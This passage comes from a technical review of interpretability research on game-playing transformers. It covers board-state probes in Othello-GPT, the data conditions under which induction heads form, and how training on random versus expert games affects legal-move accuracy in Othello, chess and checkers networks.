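| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Squares that don't affect the next move receive no clear direct influence, but the other two sources are enough for the network to learn them. Using the midpoint of each interval, the combined influence on these squares is a little under half that on the other squares. Probes accordingly read them less accurately in every layer, and the gap widens with depth. In Othello-GPT, the gap must be small at the best layer, because even if the 99.6% accurate probe made all its errors on one half of the squares, it would still be 99.2% accurate on that half.

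The widening gap fits a result from Shai and colleagues. They trained a transformer on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 distinct states of knowledge, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The researchers could not recover these states from the last layer alone, but they could from the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the recovered states closely matched the true distances (*R*² = 0.95) and were poorly explained by differences in next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The network thus distinguished between states that give the same next-token prediction, but lost some of these distinctions before the output.

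Something similar may happen in Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues' two-layer probe was less accurate after the last layer than after the one before. This could help reconcile the probe results with those of the 2025 study. A probe can be trained on whichever layer represents the board best, while a fine-tuned network produces its answers from the last layer. With only 100 examples, fine-tuning may rely mainly on distinctions still present in that layer, which tend to be those useful for predicting the next move.

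Toward the end of the game, the network seems to use shortcuts to find the legal moves, and its internal representation of the board also becomes less accurate. Nanda and colleagues could not tell which causes which. The shortcuts may be so reliable that tracking the board exactly no longer lowers the loss, or they may develop because the board has become too hard to compute after so many flips.

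## What data induction heads need, and why Othello does not supply it

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a sequence, they predict B when A appears again. Researchers have built several small datasets, some with vocabularies much smaller than Othello's, to find out when training produces these heads. Their results suggest that Othello creates no training pressure for a network to develop induction heads, although its moves depend heavily on earlier moves.

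### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a network reads A B C D A and has to predict the next token. To continue the pattern, it has to find the earlier A and copy the token after it, B. A transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers.

At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the position just before and adds the identity of the token there to the current position's residual stream. The stream at position 2 then encodes both its own token, B, and the previous token, A. The stream at position 3 encodes C and B, and the stream at position 4 encodes D and C.

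The induction head works in a later layer. At position 5, it compares the current token, A, with the previous token stored at each position. Position 2 matches, so it receives most of the attention weight. The head then reads the token at position 2, B, and adds a vector to the stream at position 5 that raises the logit of B.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain why this takes two layers. At the start, the vectors for B and for the second A have no information in common. A single layer could match the second A with the first, because the tokens are identical, but reading from that position would only return A.

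Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer to give the label of a queried item from a list of items and labels. They proved that 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these became large: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the queried item with the right label, and one outputs that label. When they allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

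The circuit works for any A and B, even if that pair never occurred in the training data. A table of which tokens usually follow which could not do this.

### How to recognise an induction head

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer networks without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then gave a definition that researchers can test in networks of any size. The test uses a random sequence of tokens, shown to the network twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics don't help predict the second copy.

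Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score for a random sequence of *n* tokens as

score = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed from *i* = *n* + 1 to 2*n*.

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight the head gives to position *j* when it processes position *i*. If the four tokens are K R B T, the network reads K R B T K R B T. At position 5, the second K, the formula takes the weight on position 2, which holds R. A head that always puts its full weight on the correct position scores 1. With the usual *n* of 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

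The score measures only where a head attends. To measure copying, researchers calculate how much the head's output contributes to the logit of the correct token. They can also check whether the whole network completes the repeated sequence. These measures usually agree.

Induction heads attract interest largely because they may contribute to in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form early, at the same time as this ability sharply improves. Removing the heads from small networks greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Aoyama and colleagues summarise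 the result as showing that function-vector heads are responsible for in-context learning when a prompt teaches a task through a few examples. Induction heads may therefore explain less of in-context learning than Olsson and colleagues proposed, but this does not affect the evidence on how induction heads form.

### Datasets that require the circuit

To make a network develop induction heads, a dataset needs information that changes from one sequence to the next, so that the weights cannot store it. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built such a dataset from the character statistics of a small collection of Shakespeare's works, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. For most characters, the probabilities of what comes next are the same in every sequence. But each sequence also has a few trigger characters, each always followed by an output character chosen anew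 for that sequence. In one sequence, *b* might always follow *a* and *s* always follow *t*, while in the next, other characters follow *a* and *t*.

If the program draws outputs uniformly, the best a network can do when a trigger first appears is to give each possible output a probability of 1/65, for a loss of 4.17 nats. When the trigger appears again, the loss can fall to zero if the network looks up the output that followed it the first time. A two-layer transformer was over 99% accurate on these later outputs when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% accurate when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%.

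When the triggers were fixed, the induction head was active only for those characters, but when they varied, it was active for every repeated character. The network then had to select either the copied character or the one that usually comes next. In both cases, the network learned the ordinary character statistics before the induction head.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, left out the ordinary statistics. Their program creates a new Markov chain for every sequence, with random probabilities of moving from one symbol to the next, so the network can learn those probabilities only from the sequence it is reading. Most of their experiments use two or three symbols, though Aoyama and colleagues give the range as two to eight.

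With *k* symbols, the best estimate of the probability that *j* follows *i* is

(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*N*ᵢ + *k*),

where *c*ᵢⱼ counts how often *j* has followed *i* so far, and *N*ᵢ counts how often any symbol has. Suppose there are three symbols, and symbol 2 has come before symbol 1 four times, before another 2 once, and never before symbol 3. The next time a 2 appears, the best predictions are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The network approximates this with an induction head that attends to all the symbols that followed earlier 2s, so that averaging them gives their frequencies.

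The networks first gave all symbols equal probability, then predicted each symbol by how common it was in the sequence, and finally learned to use pairs. The intermediate solution seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains for which symbol frequencies were useless, the networks learned to use pairs faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of data. With a limited number of chains, a network might memorise them and identify which one it is reading, so the induction-head circuit is necessary partly because the network keeps seeing new chains.

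These experiments also separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the rules. Induction heads form with only two symbols if the relation between those symbols changes with every sequence.

### When a position is enough

A network can predict repeated sequences without an induction head if it can find the right token by its position. For example, suppose every string is a six-letter block written four times. An induction head could predict most letters after the first block, but so could a head that always attends five places back, because the letter there is the same as the one to be predicted. Such a head needs only one layer and does not compare letters. It would fail if the block length changed.

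Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out when training favours a positional shortcut of this kind. Each of their training sequences has ℓ filler tokens, a trigger and its output, another ℓ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The network has to repeat the output. If ℓ is 3, the output is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. In general, if the second trigger is at position *T*, the output is at (*T* + 1)/2, so a network can be perfectly accurate on the training data without matching tokens. The researchers tested which method the network had learned by giving it sequences with unequal numbers of filler tokens before and after the output.

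Varying ℓ between sequences does not make the shortcut wrong, since the formula still holds for every training example. It does make the shortcut harder to learn, because the network needs a separate association for each position of the second trigger, while matching works the same way at all of them. Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of spacings with

*R* = max(*q*_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(*q*_ℓ/ℓ),

where *q*_ℓ is the share of sequences with spacing ℓ. If ℓ is always 3, *R* is 1. If all values from 3 to 8 are equally common, *R* is 0.27. With values from 8 to 13, it falls further to 0.21, so longer gaps help even when the number of different gaps stays the same.

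They proved that a simplified transformer learns the induction head when *R* is low enough and the shortcut when *R* is too high. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. With more triggers, each one contributes less to the matching signal, while all of them strengthen the positional signal, so the spacings have to vary more.

The proof covers a single attention layer trained with one large step for each set of weights. The layer receives the previous token as part of its input, so the proof does not cover how a model learns a previous-token head. But Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer and found the same shift from shortcut to induction head, though more gradual, as the spacings became more varied.

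### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues measured how often and how consistently patterns have to repeat in language-like data for induction heads to form. Frequency, *P*_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability, *P*_B, is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

Their example is the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A both times, and F follows E both times. However, C follows the first B while E follows the second, and nothing follows the second F. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

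To vary frequency and reliability independently, Aoyama and colleagues used the statistics of neighbouring tokens in English web text to generate sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats, and they imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half. They combined ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 with six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and trained a two-layer network on each of the 60 resulting datasets. For each network, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head.

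The networks divided fairly clearly into those with induction heads and those without. At a frequency of 0.1, the heads formed at every reliability except 0.1 and 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, however often tokens repeated. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, even though both give the same number of repeated pairs. Frequent repetition apparently doesn't make up for low reliability.

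Aoyama and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores. The boundary, where the predicted score is 0.5, is

*P*_B = 0.156 × *P*_A^(−0.378).

It gives the following values:

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 3% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.16 |

If reliability halves, frequency has to rise about sixfold to compensate. Below a frequency of about 0.7%, the formula gives a reliability above 1, which is impossible, so no amount of consistency would be enough. This is an extrapolation, because the lowest frequency tested was 1%. The curve is also only approximate within the tested range. For example, at a frequency of 10%, heads formed at a reliability of 0.3, below the fitted 0.37.

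A further experiment tested whether repetition alone is enough for induction heads to form. The training data came from artificial processes with and without local dependence, meaning that the current token changes the probabilities of the next one. Without local dependence, no network developed induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. All the networks trained with local dependence developed them at that level of repetition. Nearer the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the data had local dependence, tokens that fell into categories, and a few very common tokens alongside many rare ones, as in natural language.

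It is not clear that induction fails without local dependence, because some networks trained without it showed partial signs of induction on other measures, including heads that contributed to the correct logit. Aoyama and colleagues note that imposing repetition makes tokens depend on one another even if the underlying process does not. They cannot explain why the heads scored low on prefix matching and high on copying. These networks may complete repeated pairs by a mechanism that the prefix-matching score does not detect.

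### Repetition in real text

The fitted boundary does not apply directly to real text. In 64-token passages from the web corpus that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. Under the formula, induction heads would require a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, but networks trained on this corpus with a 64-token context still formed them.

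One likely reason is that some passages contain much more repetition than the average. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that fewer contained a repeated pair, the heads became weaker, and when only 30% of passages contained one, the heads did not form.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each text in the training data of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, contributed to the development of an induction head. The top 10% of texts with a positive effect accounted for up to half of the total influence. The highest-ranked texts included XML files, LaTeX documents, computer code, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

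They retrained four models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, to check these estimates. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Adding copies of those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or copying the same number of random texts had little effect.

They also had a language model extract patterns from the influential texts and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised induction-head scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the retraining experiments, in-context learning improved or declined along with the heads. This is stronger evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis than a correlation alone, although Chen and colleagues do not rule out other common causes.

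Induction heads can form without highly repetitive texts, though. The altered models eventually reached similar scores, and in one test the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts during the critical period. Highly repetitive text therefore mainly affects how fast the heads form, and ordinary text contains enough repetition to produce them eventually.

Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, also contains far more repetition than the web corpus. Using GPT-2's vocabulary to split the text, Aoyama and colleagues measured a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35 in 64-token passages. This is above the fitted boundary of about 0.23.

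### Why Othello gives the circuit nothing to match

In Othello, nobody can play on the same square twice, so no token occurs more than once in a game. The frequency of repeated tokens is zero, and reliability is undefined because there are no repeated tokens after which a pattern could hold or fail. The sequence A B … A does not occur in any of the 20 million training games, so an induction head would never find a match.

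Othello games contain no repeated tokens because the rules forbid reusing a square, not because the vocabulary is small. Without that rule, a small vocabulary would be expected to produce repetition. If a program drew 60 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 60, on average about 36% of them would repeat an earlier one. Smaller vocabularies also tend to produce more repetition in text, since they split words into more pieces that can recur.

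A looser form of induction would not help either. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In Othello, such a head could match the current move with an earlier one nearby on the board, but copying the token after that earlier move would raise the probability of an occupied square. Copying an earlier move is always wrong, so the network needs to lower the probability of every square already played. An attention head can do that by attending to all earlier moves and reducing their logits, without comparing them to the current one.

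A head could avoid this problem by raising the probability of a related square that is still empty. But in random-play data, a network that correctly represents the board and whose turn it is cannot improve its predictions by using patterns in the earlier moves.

It therefore seems very unlikely that training on these games produces induction heads. This is an inference from the rules and the experiments on other data, and there appears to be no published measurement of prefix matching in an Othello network. The closest is a rough classification of attention heads by Hazineh and colleagues. Besides the heads that follow one player's moves, they found some that attend to the first move and others that attend to one of the latest two. They could not classify about half of the heads in the seventh layer and a quarter of those in the eighth.

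Their categories do not include induction heads, but this is weak evidence that there are none. They examined the heads on Othello games, in which no token recurs, so they could not have detected an induction head, which would have had nothing to match. One of their categories does resemble part of the induction circuit, since a head that attends to the second-to-last move has the same attention pattern as a previous-token head. However, the network may use that head only to work out recent flips.

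A researcher could easily test this inference directly by giving Othello-GPT 29 random squares twice in a row, which fits within its limit of 59 tokens, and calculating each head's prefix-matching score. A low score for every head would support the inference. A high score would be surprising but hard to interpret, because the network has never received a sequence with repeated squares and might respond in arbitrary ways.

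Order matters in Othello even if the network forms no induction heads. As the two games with the same four squares showed, the network has to combine different tokens in order to work out the board, and the sequence of those tokens affects the result, whereas an induction head only has to find an earlier copy of one token. A dataset can depend strongly on order without giving the network any reason to learn a particular mechanism for using earlier tokens.

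### Games in which tokens recur

Chess has many repeated tokens. In Toshniwal and colleagues' notation, a game with 40 moves by each player contains at least 160 tokens that name squares. There are only 64 squares, so at least 96 of these tokens, or 60%, are repeats. It is harder to predict how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. A knight that moves back and forth between two squares creates repeated pairs, but a square can also recur with a different piece on it, or as the end of a move instead of its start.

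Tokens can also recur in Chawla and colleagues' Othello variant, in which flanked discs disappear. The variant is a useful comparison because it has the same 64 squares as the standard game and the program still picks moves at random. If repetition alone produces induction heads, they should be more common in networks trained on the variant. If they form only when copying adds information, they should be rare in networks trained on either game, because knowing the board is enough for optimal prediction in both. A network that cannot yet compute the board accurately might still use repeated pairs as a rough guide, so researchers would have to measure induction scores throughout training.

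### What to check before training

Someone designing a dataset to study induction heads can calculate frequency and reliability from a sample of sequences before training anything. A dataset in which no token repeats within a sequence, as in Othello, is unsuitable. But high frequency and reliability are not enough, because a network may be able to store the repeated pairs in its weights.

For example, the counter described earlier moves one step forward or back at random around a ring of ten digits. In a sequence of 64 digits, the frequency is at least 0.84 and the reliability at least 0.79, far above Aoyama and colleagues' boundary. Yet a fixed table of which digits can follow each digit gives the lowest possible loss. The boundary does not apply here because it comes from data in which the researchers imposed more repetition than the underlying token statistics would produce.

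We therefore also need to compare two ideal predictors. Both have the fixed rules built in and can track any hidden state, such as a board, but only one can look up earlier pairs. If their losses are equal, an induction head cannot improve on a network that has learned everything else. The losses are equal for the ring of digits and for Othello. In Bietti and colleagues' dataset with fixed triggers and uniform outputs, looking up the earlier pair lowers the loss by up to 4.17 nats each time a trigger reappears.

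The designer should then check whether simpler methods also work. If the gaps between repeats are always the same, a network can use position instead of matching, so the gaps should vary from sequence to sequence. Better still, the two stretches of filler in Kawata and colleagues' sequences could differ in length in training as well as in the test, which would make the positional formula wrong. If token frequencies alone give reasonably good predictions, the network may rely on them for a long time before it learns to use pairs.

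Context length also matters, but its effect depends on the data. In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the context reduced the number of training updates before induction heads appeared by about a third. Longer passages contain more repeated pairs, and each update covers more tokens. In Muşat and colleagues' lists of items and labels, by contrast, the time before induction heads appeared grew with the square of the context length. A longer list adds more wrong labels to choose from without repeating the useful pair more often.

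## Random legal moves compared with games played to win

The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, but not how often each legal move appears in the training data. Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on random play and another on championship games. The championship network predicts far more illegal moves, but it was also trained on far fewer games. Later studies, most of them on chess, help separate the effect of the kind of play from that of the number of games.

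### Illegal moves and unwise ones

Suppose a position has eight legal moves, and strong players only ever choose two of them, equally often. In random-play data, each of the eight has a probability of 1/8. In championship data, two have a probability of 1/2 and the other six have zero, just like the squares where nobody may play. The expected loss is

−Σ *P*(*m*) ln *Q*(*m*),

where *P*(*m*) is how often the data contains move *m* in this position and *Q*(*m*) is the probability the network gives it. A move that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, so training lowers its probability in the same way whether it is illegal or merely bad. A network can reach the lowest possible loss, ln 2, without being able to list the legal moves.

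Knowing the rules helps a model predict expert moves, because experts play only legal moves and the rules exclude most squares. But the training loss doesn't reward the model for identifying every legal move. Expert games also cover fewer kinds of position than random games, since strong players follow familiar openings and avoid the positions that arise from blunders.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by Balogh and Jelasity, compares chess models trained on the recorded move with models trained on all legal moves. With 16 million human games, training on all legal moves reduced illegal first choices from 0.15% to 0.02%. With 10 million random games, the same change left the rate at about 0.15%, as one would expect if random play already covers the legal moves evenly. Human games therefore leave out information about the rules, although with this many games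 the loss in accuracy is small.

### The championship network

Li and colleagues collected 140,526 championship games from two websites and used 80% of them, about 112,000, for training. The training set of random games is nearly 180 times as large. The network trained on championship games had an illegal move as its top prediction 5.17% of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games.

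The championship network also represents the board less accurately than the random-play network. Two-layer probes on the championship network got 12.8% of squares wrong after the first layer, 9.4% (about six per board) after the fourth, where they did best, and 12.4% after the last. On the random-play network, the error rate kept falling until the seventh layer, where it reached about one square per board. The championship network's later layers may mainly compute which legal move a strong player would choose, or the network may have had too few games to learn further corrections to the board.

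On the network trained on games played to win, linear probes had an error rate of at least 23.6%, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. These probes, though, classified pieces as black or white, which linear probes do poorly even on the random-play network. Nanda and colleagues solved this problem by labelling pieces "mine" or "theirs" instead, but they studied only the random-play network.

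Li and colleagues also used their one-square edits to map which squares influence each network's predictions. In the random-play network, these are nearly always the squares that make the move legal. In the championship network, those squares usually matter too, but so do many others across the board. Li and colleagues attribute the wider influence to strategy, because a good move depends on the whole position.

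This explanation is plausible, but the maps show only a few example positions. The edits also rely on the probes, which misclassify about six squares per board in the championship network. An edit meant for one square may therefore disturb others, and the method itself could cause some of the scattered influence.

### Two openings, one board

Vafa and colleagues ran their compression and distinction tests on both of Li and colleagues' networks. The compression test measures whether a network treats sequences the same way when they lead to the same board, and the distinction test measures whether it separates sequences that lead to different boards. A perfect network scores 1 on every measure.

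| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random play | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network's compression score is no better than an untrained network's, but the test is harder for a network trained on expert games, even one that tracks the board perfectly. The 1% threshold for accepting a move suits random play, where few probabilities fall near it. In expert play, a poor but legal move might have a probability of 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after another. A single such difference in 30 long continuations fails the pair. Recall has a similar problem because it counts legal moves that no expert would make, which a good predictor of expert play should reject.

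Vafa and colleagues also took the test boards from random games, the kind only the random-play network was trained on. So although the scores show a real difference between the networks, we can't tell from them how much of it comes from errors in tracking the board.

A second experiment avoids the threshold. The network generates a game, and at each turn there is a fixed probability that the researchers replace its move with another legal one. The network then only has to find one legal move in the new position. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal to the end when the researchers chose the replacement moves at random.

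| Share of moves replaced | Championship games | Random play |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Choosing the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability produced similar results. With 1% of moves replaced, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement. If all of those games stayed legal, as they did in the first row, about three-quarters of the games with a replacement must have included an illegal move.

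A network that always plays its top-ranked move probably follows a few well-known lines, which would explain the perfect score without replacements despite an error rate of 5.17% per move. Li and colleagues measured that error rate on positions from thousands of different games.

We would expect some of the failures after a replacement from ordinary inaccuracy alone. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, gave the championship network 1,000 random games and found that its predicted move was legal 95% of the time on average, falling to 88% after 15 moves. If each prediction had an independent 5% chance of being illegal, only about 6% of games with a tenth of the moves replaced would stay legal, close to the 5% that Vafa and colleagues found. With half of the moves replaced, the network chooses only about 30 moves, so about a fifth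 of the games should stay legal, but only 1% did. Games that mix expert and random moves may be harder for the network than purely random ones.

### The effect of dataset size

The 95% figure suggests that the championship network is about as accurate on random games as on expert ones, so its errors could come mainly from training on too few games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained networks on different amounts of Li and colleagues' data. The table gives the share of illegal first choices for a network with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch.

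| Training games | Championship games | Random play |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| About 20 million (all random games) | – | below 0.1% |

With 20,000 games of each kind, all seven architectures made fewer errors on championship games than on random ones. Even 2 million random games gave a higher error rate than 120,000 championship games. The random-play network's advantage on this measure therefore depends on its very large dataset.

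Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on its own kind of game, which favours the championship networks, because expert games resemble one another and the most popular reply is usually legal. But Rohekar and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' championship network had an error rate of about 5% on random games, lower than that of Yuan and Søgaard's network after training on 200,000 random games. The two networks were trained differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

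Balogh and Jelasity made a cleaner comparison in chess, using the same architecture and training procedure for random games and high-quality human games. After training on 500,000 games, the network's first-choice move was legal 96.34% of the time for random games and 96.40% for human games.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that Li and colleagues' dataset of championship Othello games was too small. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times the number of games in the championship dataset. A 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. In a random sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating stored games. A network can therefore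 learn an accurate board representation from human games if there are enough of them.

However, more data does not always make up for narrow data. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on routes through Manhattan. One dataset had 2.9 million shortest paths, and another had 31 million paths that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths. The network trained on the second dataset was larger and saw ten times as many routes, but it scored no better on compression (0.05, against 0.10 for the first) and coped slightly worse with detours. A network trained on 91 million random walks produced valid routes 97% of the time even when half of its turns were replaced. Random routes apparently helped in a way that extra purposeful routes did not, although the random dataset was also the largest.

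Joshi, Sharma and Modi (*CheckersGPT*, 2024) found the opposite pattern in checkers from the one seen in Othello. They trained networks on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones, written character by character. An eight-layer network trained on the human games made legal moves 99% of the time, while the network trained on random games produced very few valid games even after 600,000 training steps. Yet probes recovered the board state about equally well from both networks.

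This result is hard to interpret. One wrong character invalidates a whole game. Joshi and colleagues also report that training on random play was much less stable and that they had limited computing power. The human dataset is small enough that the network could have memorised many common lines. Still, the study shows that training on a large dataset of random play does not guarantee legal moves.

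Expert data also seems adequate for learning the rules when a network doesn't have to track the board. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on about 525 million complete positions, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. On ordinary test positions, the network always chose a legal move. On several kinds of position excluded from training, such as boards with three white queens or shuffled starting rows, its move was legal 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, its move was legal 90% of the time.

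This test requires only one legal move per position, so it doesn't show whether the network can recognise that bad moves are legal. But it is some evidence against the idea that the championship Othello network fails because expert games don't teach the rules. That network's inaccurate representation of the board is a better explanation for its failures.

### Opponents that play only legal moves

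Ordinary test games may miss the positions in which a network fails, so Balogh and Jelasity used opponents that always play legally to search for them. They trained 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between chess programs, and 16 million human games from Lichess, largely the same games that Karvonen used.

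The opponent plays White, and the network plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. Each test begins with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's training data. The opponent wins if the network makes an illegal move or ends the game too early. A network is sound only if it never makes either error after any sequence of legal moves, so one failure shows that the network is unsound.

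None of the 24 networks was sound. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded in over 97% of games against every network trained on random play, compared with about 39% against the network trained on Lichess games with the usual objective.

Soundness is a very strict standard, and Othello-GPT trained on random play doesn't meet it either, since 0.01% of its top predictions are illegal. Still, the gap between chess and Othello is large. When the opponent always played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, the chess network trained on 10 million random games failed 51.6% of the time. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiment, replacing half of the moves in the same way caused failures in only 3% of games. Chess has more complicated rules and longer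 games, and the chess network was trained on half as many games.

The most surprising results came against an opponent that moved at random. The table covers networks trained to predict the recorded move. Its last column is the share of failed games divided by the average game length, because a longer game gives a network more chances to fail.

| Training games | Games with a failure | Average length (moves) | Failures per 100 moves |
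|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 92.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 106.5 | 0.6 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 65.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 million between programs | 14.9% | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7% | 50.4 | 0.2 |

Networks trained on large collections of games played to win handled random moves much better than the network trained on random games. Dataset size does not fully explain this, because the 8 million games between programs are fewer than the 10 million random ones. Game length explains part of the difference. A network that has learned good play probably checkmates a random opponent quickly, whereas a game between two random players can go on for a long time. Per move, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to threefold for the Lichess network and from more than fourfold to about twofold for the network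 trained on games between programs. When the networks are trained on 500,000 games each, the difference per move almost disappears.

Length also matters because no training game had more than 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. The clearest examples are their networks trained to give all legal moves equal probability. The one trained on Lichess games chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests but failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent. It was trained on the same games as the network that failed in only 10.7%, but its training did not favor good moves, and its games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening. Many of the failures are therefore probably due to the length limit rather than a poorer grasp of the rules.

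Balogh and Jelasity also divide failures into illegal moves and false endings. The random opponent provoked illegal moves in 9.3% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, 12.1% against the network trained on games between programs, and 4.9% against the network trained on Lichess games. The two categories account for under half of the random-play network's failures, so its illegal-move rate makes it look much less fragile than its total failure rate does. Malformed moves beyond the length limit might explain the rest, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

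Balogh and Jelasity instead attribute the Lichess network's apparent strength to its concentration of probability on a few good moves, which tends to return the game to familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random ones. After 20 random moves, the random opponent's success rate against this network rose from 10.7% to 24.4%, and after 60 it reached 49.5%. The look-ahead opponent's rate rose from about 39% to 86.4%. Longer openings also bring the game closer to the 150-move limit, which may account for part of the increase. But the rates had already risen substantially after 20 moves, so the network seems to depend on familiar positions.

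### Whether the chess networks use the board

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each network's last layer. They conclude that in most of the networks, the board found this way plays no causal role in predicting moves.

One opponent chooses the legal move that makes the probe's board least accurate. This should be an effective attack if the network relies on that board, but it often succeeded in fewer games than random moves did. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves. Game length complicates this comparison too, because games against this opponent averaged 44 moves and games against the random one averaged 107. Failures per move were therefore about twice as common against this opponent, although most of them were false endings.

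The other evidence is stronger. When this attack led to an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board as well. For the networks trained on the larger datasets, at most a third of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer, and the direction that would improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network.

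Some networks were also trained to predict both the move and the board. With large datasets, the probes then recovered nearly every square correctly, but the networks were hardly any harder to defeat. A network can evidently store an accurate board in its last layer without using it to choose moves.

These findings are consistent with the successful edits in Othello, which changed the board representation in the middle layers or in several consecutive layers. Edits in the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network also had almost no effect, probably because the network has mostly chosen its move by then. Balogh and Jelasity's probes could therefore have missed a board representation that the network used in earlier layers.

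Karvonen's experiments suggest that chess networks use an internal representation of the board when choosing moves. He found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled new moves. This edit raised the share of the 16-layer network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, though it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct. The network had learned from human games on Lichess, so training on games played to win does not prevent a network from using its representation of the board.

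### What the players add

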